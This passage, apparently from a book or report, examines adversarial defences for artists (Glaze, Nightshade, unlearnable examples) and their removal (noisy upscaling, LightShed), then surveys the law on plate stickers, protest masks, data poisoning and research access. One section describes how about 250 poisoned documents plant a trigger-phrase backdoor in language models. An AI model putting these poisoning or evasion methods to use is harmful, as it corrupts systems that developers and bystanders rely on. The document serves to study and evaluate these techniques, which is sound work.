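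This is a good defence of the clothes as protest, and a wearer who would happily give her name to a reporter loses nothing if the camera recognises her. But the defence doesn't help someone who could lose her job or her freedom if her employer or the police learned she was there. She needs a pattern that works, and a seller who has tested a pattern only on a screen shouldn't let her think it works. Borsukiewicz and colleagues concede that covering the face is usually simpler and gives stronger anonymity than their paint, though some places forbid masks at protests.

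## Whether altered artworks and poisoned data stop unauthorised AI training

In an early case of imitation by AI, a Reddit user trained an image generator on drawings by the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and released it for anyone to use. An imitator starts with an existing generator and fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further, on as few as 20 of the artist's pictures. This takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card, according to *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023). By contrast, the companies that build generators train them on hundreds of millions of pictures or more, and any one illustrator's work is a tiny share.

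A tool meant to protect an artist can achieve one of three aims and fail at the others. It can keep a forger's imitations from looking like her work, lead an AI company to leave her pictures out of its training data, or make using pictures without permission so expensive that paying for them looks attractive.

### How Glaze disguises a style

Face cloaks such as Fawkes work poorly against image generators. A face recogniser's features mostly describe identity, but a generator has to reproduce whole pictures, so its features also describe objects, positions and colours. A cloak can make only small changes to an image, and one that shifts all of these features uses up those changes on things unrelated to style.

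Glaze, which a University of Chicago group released in March 2023, gets round this by repainting the picture first. Suppose an illustrator wants to post a charcoal portrait x. The program picks a target style T that is clearly different from hers, such as Van Gogh's oils, and has a public model Ω repaint the same portrait in that style. It then looks for the perturbation r that solves

minimise ‖Φ(x + r) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖², with LPIPS(x, x + r) ≤ 0.05

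Φ is a generator's feature extractor, and LPIPS measures visible difference, as it does in LowKey. Both pictures show the same face in the same pose, so the perturbation mainly has to change the features that carry style. People still see the cloaked portrait as a charcoal drawing, but a generator fine-tuned on many such pictures learns to associate the illustrator's name with a style closer to Van Gogh's.

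Shan and colleagues had a reason to expect Glaze to stay effective longer than Fawkes. A face recogniser outputs a name, so a countermeasure that removes most of a face cloak's effect may fully restore the right name. An image generator's output varies continuously, so if a third of Glaze's style shift remains, imitated charcoal drawings will still show some thick brushwork, and a customer may not want them.

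They tested this by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, on works by four living artists and 195 historical ones. For 13 of these artists, they showed other artists four imitations next to four originals and asked whether the protection had succeeded. Between 4% and 5% said yes when the model had been fine-tuned on uncloaked pictures, and 93% to 94% when it had been fine-tuned on cloaked ones. When only a quarter of an artist's pictures were cloaked, 87% said yes. At least 92% did so in a test on scenario.gg, a commercial service whose model the researchers couldn't inspect.

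The raters also counted protection as successful when an imitation was merely ugly, which affected the tests of countermeasures. In one test, the forger added random noise to the cloaked pictures before training. The noise weakened the cloak, but the generator learned to produce noisy pictures. Cleaning up those pictures afterwards left visible flaws, and the raters still judged Glaze successful over 85% of the time. The researchers did not report what happens if the forger adds noise to the cloaked pictures and then cleans them before training.

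### Imitating cloaked art anyway

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested simple countermeasures to cloaking. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists and cloaked 18 pictures by each with one of three similar tools, Glaze 1.1.1, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, at settings meant to give the most protection. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with a standard public script.

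For each artist, the researchers used ten prompts to generate imitations from a model trained on cloaked art. Five people compared each imitation with one from a model trained on uncloaked art. The success rate is the share of these 50 comparisons won by the imitation trained on cloaked art, averaged over one question about style and another about quality. A rate of 50% means the cloak made no difference, and a rate near 0% means it worked almost perfectly.

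Glaze was weaker than expected even when the forger didn't try to get around it. His imitations of cloaked art won 30% of comparisons with imitations of uncloaked art. In the original study, imitation had failed 4% of the time on uncloaked art and succeeded 6% of the time on cloaked art. A forger's picture should win only if his own imitation succeeds or the other one fails, so Hönig and colleagues calculated that he should win at most 6% + 4% = 10% of the time. They attribute the difference mainly to small changes in the fine-tuning script, which the artist can't control. Some of it may also come from the raters, who were paid online workers rather than artists and may have preferred an attractive picture in the wrong style.

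The most effective single countermeasure was noisy upscaling, which adds random noise to the cloaked picture and then enlarges it with a publicly available upscaling model. Because that model was trained on noisy pictures, it removes the added noise along with much of the cloak. The forger then trains a model on the clean-looking result. The median success rate was above 40% against each of the three tools. It was similar for contemporary artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%), so being less well known didn't protect artists.

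At a rate of 40%, raters still preferred the imitation made from uncloaked art three times out of five. This offers some protection, but very little to an illustrator whose customers would accept a cheap copy.

Hönig and colleagues also let the forger use whichever of four countermeasures had worked best for each prompt, and he then beat the baseline against every cloaking tool. This comparison favours him because he had four attempts to the baseline's one. If all five pictures were equally good on average, the best would be one of his 80% of the time. Real forgers do try several times, though, so the test is fairly realistic even if it exaggerates the weakness of the cloaks.

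Protection varied widely between artists. It was strongest for those whose style the generator couldn't imitate well even from uncloaked art, so the cloak contributed little to some of the apparent successes. Artists can't tell from the tools which group they are in.

### The Glaze team's answer

The researchers told the toolmakers about their results before publishing. The Glaze Project confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, and released version 2.1 with changes to resist it. It objected that noisy upscaling removes details of the original art along with the cloak, which especially damages faces and textured or high-contrast pictures. It later added that the researchers' own code produced better pictures than the version it had first tested. The Glaze Project supported 2.1 with only sample pictures, so we can't compare its performance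 with the earlier success rates.

The two groups disagree more about the risks of imperfect protection. Hönig and colleagues worry that people who trust a weak tool may publish more, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did about face cloaks. The Glaze Project takes the Hönig paper to make a stronger claim, that imperfect protection is worse than none, and answers that people rely on spam filters and virus scanners even though attackers sometimes defeat them.

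The comparison with spam filters applies only to future pictures. The Glaze Project expects artists to cloak their pictures again after an update, but doing so can't change the copies a forger already has. The damage may be limited for artists who produce a lot. In the Glaze team's survey, over 40% of artists with work online expected to increase their number of online pieces by more than 25% within a year. More than 81% said their style had changed over their careers, and half of those were less concerned about someone copying their old style.

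Whether Glaze is worth using therefore depends on what the artist would do without it. If she has to post her portfolio to get commissions, applying a cloak takes a few minutes and slightly reduces image quality, and it might deter a careless forger. If she would otherwise keep the pictures offline, posting them because she trusts the cloak could leave her worse off.

The Glaze team warned in 2023 that a future countermeasure might expose art that people had already cloaked. On its website, the team calls Glaze "not a permanent solution" and says it does little for styles that generators already know, such as impressionism. The same page says that cropping, compressing or adding noise to a picture doesn't break Glaze because the cloak "is not brittle". This is hard to reconcile with the cloak losing much of its effect when someone used a different training script. The latest version listed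 on The Glaze Project's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* is 2.2. The announcement there mentions support for new graphics cards but no new resistance to attack.

### How Nightshade teaches a generator that dogs are cats

Glaze has almost no effect on a company that trains a new generator, because the cloaked pictures are such a small part of its data. The same group designed Nightshade for that case. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) start by observing that even a huge data set contains few pictures of most things. In one set of 600 million pictures, over 92% of the nouns they checked each appeared in the captions of fewer than 240,000, so someone who wants to corrupt a single concept has to outweigh only the pictures of that concept.

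The crude way is to label pictures of cats as dogs. With 1,000 of them, this worked more than 90% of the time, but a company can easily find captions that don't fit their pictures. Nightshade leaves the caption correct and changes the features. It takes a real photograph x of a dog with an honest caption, has a public generator make a picture a of a typical cat, and solves

minimise ‖F(x + r) − F(a)‖², with LPIPS(x, x + r) ≤ 0.07

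where F is a public generator's feature extractor. People and caption checkers still find a dog. A generator trained on the picture learns to associate the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

Each poisoned picture also has more influence than an ordinary one, because the poisoned pictures all push the generator's weights towards the same typical cat. Real photographs of dogs differ in breed, pose and background, so they push the weights in slightly different directions and their effects partly cancel out.

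After training on about 100 poisoned pictures, generators asked for a dog began to produce cats. With 200, the attack succeeded more than 84% of the time, and 72% to 90% of the time when the pictures were made using a different model from the one under attack. The damage spread to related words such as "puppy" and "husky", so users couldn't avoid it by rephrasing their requests. When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts with 100 pictures each, the generator's pictures became visibly worse even for unrelated requests.

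One hundred poisoned pictures can be a large share of the training data on a subject. Three of the four generators in the study had already been trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, and the researchers updated them with 100,000 new ones. If about 0.1% of those showed dogs, as in the larger data set, the update contained about 100 clean pictures of dogs, so 100 poisoned ones would have made up half of the dog pictures. The 25,000 poisoned pictures that spoiled the whole generator would have made up a fifth of the data if added to an update of that size. A company that adds 100 million pictures at a time would dilute both amounts.

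The fourth generator, which the researchers trained from scratch on a million pictures, is better evidence about scale. There the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion to the clean ones, and averaged 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. If the same share held for the set of 600 million, an attack would need roughly these numbers:

| Concept | Related pictures in the set | Poisoned pictures needed (2%) |
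|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 19,700,000 | 394,000 |
| Dragon | 624,000 | 12,500 |
| Anime | 216,000 | 4,300 |
| Alien | 72,000 | 1,400 |

Nobody has tested whether the proportion holds that far. If it does, one illustrator can't change what a generator learns about portraits, though thousands of artists who agreed on a target might change what it learns about aliens. The easiest target would be something hardly anyone else draws. If a studio's character appears in 500 pictures online, ten poisoned ones would make up 2%. Shan and colleagues similarly suggest that Disney could poison its own pictures of Cinderella and coordinate with other owners on a shared concept such as "mermaid".

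The Nightshade paper also tests several defences a company might use. Discarding pictures that gave a generator an unusually high loss removed fewer than half the poisoned ones, and checking captions against pictures caught 47%. The paper argues that Nightshade would still be useful if detection improved, because a company that discards the poisoned pictures has stopped training on them, as their owners wanted.

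### Noise that leaves nothing to learn

Unlearnable examples try to make data worthless instead of harmful. Most adversarial examples raise a model's loss, but *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) proposes noise that lowers it. Write θ for the model's weights and yᵢ for the correct label of picture xᵢ. The person protecting the pictures looks for perturbations that solve

minimise over θ and all the rᵢ the average of L(f(xᵢ + rᵢ; θ), yᵢ), with ‖rᵢ‖ ≤ ε

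In other words, she trains a surrogate and adjusts the noise at the same time, with both working towards the lowest possible loss.

A model learns little from an image with a low loss because training changes the weights in proportion to the error. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5. Under the usual loss, −ln p, training raises that label's score in proportion to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If noise added to the image raises the probability to 0.99, that figure falls to 0.01, a fiftieth as much. The model may have learned only that one faint pattern goes with cats and another with dogs, in which case it fails on new photographs, which have neither.

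The paper reports that the noise works on whole pictures or small patches, resists common data filtering methods, and can protect a single category. It includes a case study on face recognition. It also says that many practical obstacles stand in the way of large-scale use. For example, someone who posts a few hundred pictures can protect only those. A company can still learn what a cat looks like from other people's pictures, and the person has no way of checking that it learned nothing from theirs.

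Unlearnable examples work only if the company trains on the pictures without altering the added noise. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) proposes turning the protected pictures into "learnable examples" that can again be used to train a model. Hönig and colleagues point out that unlearnable examples have the same first-mover disadvantage as cloaks.

### Detecting and removing the perturbation

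Shan and colleagues argue that a picture is protected if a company detects that it has been altered. This assumes that the company then discards the picture, but *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) showed that the company may be able to remove the alteration and keep the picture.

Their method turns the popularity of the tools against their users. Anyone can run Nightshade on pictures of their own, which gives them pairs of clean and poisoned versions. LightShed trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds something from it, on such pairs. It learns to ignore what a picture shows and to reconstruct only the perturbation. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the next steps. If r̂ is the reconstructed perturbation, LightShed computes its entropy, a measure of how much information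 it contains. An almost blank reconstruction has low entropy, while one above a threshold marks the picture as protected. LightShed then subtracts it:

x_clean = x − r̂

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. The first figure is the true-positive rate, the share of poisoned pictures detected, although the University of Cambridge calls it accuracy. If a company's collection contained a million Nightshade pictures and the rate held outside the laboratory, about 200 would go undetected. Spread over many concepts, those 200 would have no noticeable effect on a large image generator.

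The figure measures how well LightShed detects pictures altered by Nightshade, not how well a forger can imitate an artist afterwards. Foerster and colleagues also report that they successfully removed the perturbations, including Glaze's, and that one trained model could recognise several kinds of protection.

The Glaze team keeps its code private to make adaptive countermeasures harder, but this does little to stop LightShed, which needs only examples of a tool's output. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) uses general-purpose image models and needs no paired examples. Toolmakers could respond with less regular perturbations, which are harder to reconstruct, and *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* explores such designs. But if they release a new tool to the public, anyone can use it to generate new paired examples.

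Foerster's team gives its code only to researchers who ask for it, but a large company wouldn't need the code, since the paper explains the idea. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, a member of the team, describes the work as a chance to develop better defences with artists.

### What 250 poisoned documents can do

Writers might hope for better results than illustrators because of a widely reported experiment on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) from scratch on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size. The data sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (pieces of words), so the attack could still work when the poisoned share was more than 40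 times smaller.

The documents created a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the main experiments, the model produced gibberish after a rare trigger phrase and otherwise answered normally. The experiments didn't show that 250 documents make a model generally less accurate, spread a false belief to ordinary users or spoil its knowledge of a subject. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest now in use, so the experiments don't support reports that the result holds for a model of any size. The researchers placed the documents in the training data themselves, so they didn't test whether a stranger could get such documents past a company's filters.

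The result seems to conflict with Nightshade's, where the amount of poisoned data had to grow with the amount of clean data. The most likely explanation is that Nightshade's poison competes with clean examples of the same word. As the data set grows, more clean captions contain the word "dog". A made-up trigger phrase appears in no clean documents, however many the company adds, so they don't counteract what the model learns from the poisoned ones.

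For the same reason, the finding does little to help a novelist who wants to keep her books out of training. Her readers will never type the trigger, so the backdoor stays dormant and the model can substitute for her work just as well as it would without it. Someone who wanted to discredit the model could publicise the trigger, but that is sabotage and puts bystanders at risk.

### What artists expect and what they report

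By June 2023 people had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times, and Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days. According to the LightShed project's website, which cites Forbes, the two tools together had over 8.8 million downloads by 2025. These figures measure how much artists want protection, but not how many pictures people altered or how many of those a company collected.

The fullest evidence about artists' views is the Glaze team's own survey of more than 1,100 artists. Of those surveyed, 97% expected AI imitation to make some artists' jobs less secure, and 24% said it had already affected their own. Over 95% posted their work online, and 53% of those had reduced or removed it, or expected to. More than half of that group thought this would significantly affect their careers, which explains why a tool that lets them keep posting is attractive.

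The surveyed artists were also willing to accept lower image quality in exchange for protection. Over 92% would post pictures with a cloak at the strength Glaze used in its tests, and nearly a third would accept one four times as strong, which is plainly visible. More than 80% already posted watermarked or low-resolution versions. But the researchers recruited them through organisations campaigning against AI imitation, so the survey probably overstates how worried artists are in general.

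Many respondents objected less to AI art than to the lack of permission or payment. One wrote that they would have "no problem" with it if companies asked and paid. Even perfect cloaking would not get artists with this view the licensing deal they want.

The tools were harder to use than the researchers had expected. Many artists work on phones or tablets and few own a powerful graphics card, so in August 2023 the Glaze Project opened WebGlaze, a free service that does the computing on rented machines. It is available by invitation to artists who don't use generative AI. Early versions of Glaze also left visible marks, especially on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. When Glaze 2.0 came out in April 2024, the illustrator Super Furet posted that it was much less aggressive and took under two minutes on an older graphics card, according to CG Channel's *The Glaze Project releases anti-AI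 ‘style cloaking’ tool Glaze 2.0*.

Neither the Glaze team nor Hönig and colleagues followed artists over time to see whether those who used Glaze suffered fewer imitations, so this evidence doesn't show whether cloaks protected anyone's commissions. Hönig and colleagues wanted artists to judge their forgeries, but most of those they approached were reluctant to take part in a study that might show the tools' limits. A few agreed that the forgeries had captured their styles.

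### Whether scraping has become dearer

In a statement quoted in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), the Nightshade team says its tool puts a "small incremental price" on each picture that a company takes without authorisation. The team doesn't claim that the tool will destroy image generators. Adding a price is a more defensible aim than protecting every picture, because it can succeed even if companies find a way round the poison, as long as doing so costs them something.

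To deter unauthorised training by raising its cost, poisoned images would have to make it expensive enough to change what a company does. Suppose a company collects a billion pictures and pays a hundredth of a cent to check each for poison, or $100,000 in total. Licences at one dollar a picture would cost $1 billion. These figures are invented, but checking would still be cheaper than licensing if it cost a thousand times more. Shan and colleagues put the cost of training the first version of Stable Diffusion at about $600,000. A $100,000 check would be a trivial expense for a large developer, though a small one would notice it.

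Poisoning can still help an artist if a company's filter discards her pictures. Whether it does depends on whether the company finds it cheaper or safer to discard them than to remove the poison. LightShed makes the poison easier to remove, but a company with plenty of other pictures may not bother, and it may also have a legal reason not to.

There is little evidence about what companies have done in response, which fits the shortage of real-world evidence that Zhang and colleagues found. Shan and colleagues told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about Nightshade before publishing it, and said that several companies in the creative industries wanted to use it, but this doesn't show whether any developer changed how it collects pictures. OpenAI restricted some requests for pictures in the style of living artists in 2025, but this followed a public argument about imitations of the film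 company Studio Ghibli, and blocking requests doesn't change the training data. A company could also filter out poisoned pictures at its own expense without anyone outside knowing.

Artists could run their own experiment to test whether poisoning works. They could invent 100 creatures with unusual names, post many pictures of each, and poison the pictures of 50 creatures chosen at random. When a new generator came out, they would prompt it to draw all 100. If it drew the clean creatures correctly but drew the poisoned ones as something else, the poison worked. If it drew the clean creatures correctly but drew the others as if their names had never appeared in its training data, the company had probably discarded the poisoned pictures. If it drew both groups equally well, the poison had no effect.

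## What the law permits

The legality of evasion depends mostly on what a person alters and where they use it, because most of the rules don't mention adversarial perturbations. They concern number plates, masks at protests, other people's computers and copyright. An illustrator who cloaks a drawing and a driver who prints a computed pattern around her number plate may use the same algorithm, but the driver risks jail in Florida.

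### Number plates that cameras can't read

The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* reports that Benn Jordan, a musician and engineer, computed patterns that leave a number plate legible to people but make plate-reading software misread or miss it. One version is a sticker with small dots. Another researcher, Max Harari, leaves the plate uncovered and puts a computed greyscale pattern on the frame around it. The Blaze quotes his complaint that plate readers record every passing car without a warrant and usually without public oversight.

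Florida forbids drivers to put any material on or around a licence plate that interferes with its legibility, its "detectability" or a camera's ability to record it. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (2025) made knowingly doing so a second-degree misdemeanour, rather than a traffic infraction, from 1 October 2025. WIOD's *New License Plate Law Imposes Stricter Penalties For Obscured Plates* (2025) gives the maximum penalty as a $500 fine and 60 days in jail. Because the rule covers recording as well as legibility, showing that a police officer could read the plate is not a defence.

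The act also created an offence of buying or possessing a "license plate obscuring device", with the same penalty. Making or selling one is a first-degree misdemeanour, and using one to commit a crime or escape arrest for it is a felony. The older rule applies only if the material interferes with the plate, whereas the new offence covers any device designed to do so. Attaching a patterned frame that fools no camera may therefore be lawful under the older rule, even though owning it may be a crime under the new one.

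It isn't clear that a sticker is a "manual, electronic, or mechanical device", as the new offence requires. Louis Rossmann, a right-to-repair campaigner, objects that Florida has criminalised tools that challenge surveillance even if people can still read the plate and nobody uses them in a crime, according to Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras Could Still Send*. He reads the act correctly. It has no exception for research, so an academic who builds a frame to test plate readers in a private car park possesses the same device as a car thief. The driver's purpose matters mainly if it is criminal, because the penalty is then higher.

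There is still a reason to treat plates more strictly than faces. A plate's only function is to identify a car, and a driver who hits a cyclist should not be able to hide the plate. But every American state requires a plate, so a driver can't opt out of the cameras without giving up her car.

### Face coverings at protests

In England and Wales, it became an offence on 29 June 2026 to wear or use an item that conceals someone's identity in an area the police have designated because of a protest. Under sections 157 to 159 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, an inspector can designate an area for up to 24 hours if they reasonably believe that a protest may take place there and is likely to involve offences, and that designating the area would help to prevent those offences. A superintendent can add another 24 hours. The maximum penalty is a month in prison and a £1,000 fine.

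The police could already order people in some areas to remove face coverings. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government explains that people would obey, walk somewhere else and put the covering back on. It says it wants to stop protesters hiding their identity to avoid conviction. But the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the wearer planned or committed any other crime. A teacher who covers her face only because she fears her employer will identify her still commits the offence.

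She would have a defence if she could prove that she wore the item for health, religious observance or work. Avoiding face recognition is not one of the accepted reasons. A researcher paid to test a patterned snood might therefore have a defence that a protester wearing the same snood lacks. *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide by the civil liberties group Liberty, warns that the police can arrest someone who has a good defence, and that she would then have to prove it afterwards. Liberty also lists protection from police surveillance and from exposure online among the reasons people cover their faces.

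Opponents of the offence linked it to face recognition while it was still in a bill. Big Brother Watch's *Crime and Policing Bill Report Stage Briefing* (2026) argued that a mask ban was especially dangerous when the police were using more live and retrospective face recognition. In the House of Lords on 13 January 2026, Lord Strasburger complained that the bill mentioned the technology without controlling it, as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records. The police can now place cameras on the approaches to a march, as they did in London in May 2026, and designate the area around it.

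*Legislating against concealing identity at protests* (Whetton, 2025) says such laws could conflict with the rights to free expression and assembly in Articles 10 and 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Governments may restrict both rights if the restriction is proportionate to a legitimate aim such as preventing crime. A court might accept a designation after a riot but reject one for a peaceful march where the police expected only minor offences.

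Section 157 does not specify whether the item has to conceal identity from people or from software. A snood that covers most of the face may conceal it from both. The computed make-up tested at Ben-Gurion University left the wearer recognisable to anyone who knew her, but usually prevented the software from recognising her. A court would have to decide whether she had "concealed" her identity and whether make-up is an "item". Florida's plate law avoids the first question by referring to the ability to record a plate.

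American mask laws vary by state and county. Many of the older ones were aimed at the Ku Klux Klan. In *State v. Miller* (1990), Georgia's supreme court upheld such a law, but only for masks worn to conceal identity when the wearer should know that others will fear violence. That reading would protect most peaceful marchers. In *Church of the American Knights v. Kerik* (2004), a case about a Klan group, a federal appeals court upheld New York's broader ban on masked gatherings and found no constitutional right to hide one's face at a demonstration. New York repealed the ban in 2020, when it was telling people to wear masks against Covid-19. Nassau County, on Long Island, passed its own ban in August 2024, with exceptions for health and religion.

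### Cloaked pictures and the right to reserve them

People are generally free to alter their own photographs and drawings before posting them, but other uses can have stricter rules. British passport rules, for example, forbid photographs altered by software, so a cloaked photograph is not acceptable on a passport application, where an official needs it to identify the applicant.

Artists in the European Union can also object to AI training by stating that they reserve their rights. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For works online, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of an appropriate way to do this. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has also required companies that provide general-purpose AI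 models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

An illustrator who adds such a notice in plain, machine-readable form has a much clearer claim than one who relies on a cloak. Shan and colleagues call Nightshade a "do-not-train" filter. Members of the Glaze team go further in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023) and suggest that applying Glaze probably counts as explicitly opting out. But the directive requires an express reservation, and a cloak is designed to be hard to notice. Their argument would be stronger if companies routinely ran detectors such as LightShed, since they would then know which pictures had been cloaked.

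A cloak might offer some protection where the notice does not. Article 3 of the directive lets research organisations mine works for scientific research even if the owner has objected. In September 2024, a court in Hamburg applied the German version of this exception to LAION, a non-profit that had copied a photographer's picture while building a public data set for AI training. A commercial developer can later use such a data set, but it would need its own legal basis for any copies it makes.

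### Deliberate poisoning

Criminal law becomes relevant when someone intends to damage another person's system. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, as amended, makes it a crime to knowingly transmit information and thereby intentionally cause unauthorised damage to a protected computer, which in practice includes almost any computer connected to the internet. "Damage" includes any impairment to the integrity of data or a program. Section 3 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer with intent to impair a program or the reliability of data, or being reckless as to whether the act will do so. Congress and Parliament wrote these laws with viruses and intruders in mind, but poisoning a training set fits their wording on impairment quite well.

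The rest of the definition fits less well if the poison is on the artist's own website, because she sends nothing to the company, whose software copies the picture from her site. She could say that she published a drawing and the company chose to train on it. A prosecutor could answer that she expected the copying and designed the drawing to do damage. Labeling the picture as poisoned strengthens her argument, because a company that ignores the label has accepted the risk, but telling her followers that she wants to break the model weakens it.

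Suppose she instead creates 50 accounts with a chatbot company and submits false corrections through its feedback form. She now sends the data to the company's computers herself, and has probably accepted terms that forbid interference with the service. The company could close her accounts or sue her for breach of contract even if she were never prosecuted. In their essay on civil disobedience, Tanner and colleagues describe the legal status of poisoning by individuals as unclear. They think it may be criminal under American or British computer misuse law and would probably breach AI companies' terms of service.

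### Whether removing a cloak is illegal

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* raises, but doesn't settle, the question of whether a forger who strips Glaze from a drawing breaks this rule. If the forger does, the artist could sue over the removal itself without proving that training infringed her copyright or that the imitation copied any particular picture, which is difficult because copyright doesn't protect a style.

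The statute's definition makes it hard to treat a cloak as an access control. A measure controls access if, in its ordinary operation, people need information or a process authorised by the owner to reach the work, as they do with a password. A cloak makes a copy of a drawing less useful for one purpose, but anyone who visits the page can still see and download the drawing without removing the cloak.

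Bypassing a protection measure may still be illegal even if everyone can see the work. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) cites a 2024 decision that bypassing YouTube's measures against downloading was probably a violation, although anyone can watch the videos. Unlike Glaze, however, YouTube's measures stop an ordinary user from obtaining a copy of the file.

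European law may protect the artist better. The 2001 copyright directive covers measures designed to restrict acts that the owner has not authorised, such as encryption, scrambling "or other transformation of the work", and a perturbation is such a transformation. But the directive protects only effective measures, meaning those that achieve the intended protection, so the legal claim against removing a cloak is weaker if the cloak works poorly. The forger could cite the experiments in which imitations of cloaked art were nearly as good as those of uncloaked art.

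If courts extended these rules to cloaks, the rules might restrict both forgers and researchers who test cloaks. The DMCA separately prohibits distributing circumvention tools, and the temporary exemptions the US government grants apply only to acts of circumvention. A researcher could then be allowed to purify a cloaked picture but not to publish the program she used.

### The duty to resist adversarial examples

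The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts obligations on operators and their suppliers. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These systems include many used in policing, hiring, credit and biometric identification. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that paragraph 4 deals with accidental problems and paragraph 5 with deliberate ones, including adversarial examples. For example, paragraph 4 applies if a face recogniser fails because a woman is wearing ordinary sunglasses, but paragraph 5 applies if it fails because her frames carry a pattern computed to fool it.

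Paragraph 5 requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Nolte and colleagues at one point paraphrase this term as "malicious third parties", and the difference matters to the people a system is used on. A dissident who dodges a police camera is unauthorised even though she isn't malicious, and none of the requirements that Nolte and colleagues describe contains an exception for her.

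The article doesn't make her evasion illegal, however, because it imposes no duty on subjects. It also leaves suppliers some choice of method. The duty applies to the whole system, although research on robustness mostly concerns models, as Nolte and colleagues point out. A bank might therefore be able to meet it partly by checking that video comes from a live camera. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, and a company that follows approved standards is presumed to comply. The act's stated aims include protecting fundamental rights, so the people writing the standards would have some basis for considering subjects, but nothing in Article 15 obliges them to.

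The standards were late, which is the main reason legislators postponed the duty. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines. The new dates come from the text published by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database:

| High-risk system | Original date for Article 15 | Date after the 2026 amendments |
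|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as policing, hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Parts of regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A police force that installs a face recogniser in 2027 may therefore have until 2030 before European law requires anyone to harden it against disguises.

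### What researchers may test

An auditor who sends invented applications to a lender usually breaks the lender's terms of service. Researchers long worried that this was also a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. The academics in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) planned to create fake profiles on recruitment websites to test for discrimination. A federal court in Washington, D.C. held that breaking a public website's terms would not violate the act's rules on access.

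The Supreme Court narrowed the same rules in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a database of number plates for money. The court held that he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his department forbade using it for that purpose. The court compared access to a gate that is either open or closed. The gate is open to an auditor who uses an ordinary account and sees only what other customers see. The court did not decide whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can, so some legal risk remains.

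In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't prevent companies from suing. It also defines this research as work on security flaws, so a test of whether a credit model discriminates may not qualify.

Copyright law creates a separate risk for researchers who bypass a technical barrier. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* lists attacks on machine learning systems, penetration testing, and some forms of auditing and scraping among the activities with the greatest risk under the DMCA. Much research on bias uses a system in the normal way, for example by sending a lender 2,000 applications through its standard form, and probably bypasses no barrier. A researcher who automates the process and defeats a CAPTCHA might bypass one.

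In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption from the DMCA's ban on circumvention to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress, who decides on such requests every three years, refused in October. The Copyright Office had concluded that the obstacles the researchers described, such as suspended accounts, came from companies' control of their platforms and not from the ban. This implies that much of the research doesn't need an exemption, but it leaves companies free to suspend researchers' accounts.

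Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 gives approved researchers a right to request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. The detailed procedure took effect in October 2025, and in December the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The right doesn't cover a lender's credit model, and it doesn't permit researchers to attack a system. The amended AI Act lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights obtain documentation about a system when they need it for their work. An independent auditor would have to persuade one of these bodies to request the documentation.

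In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a broader solution, in which AI companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because researchers testing a model can be hard to tell apart from abusers, and a company can end a study without going to court by closing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers, so that companies would not choose who evaluates them.

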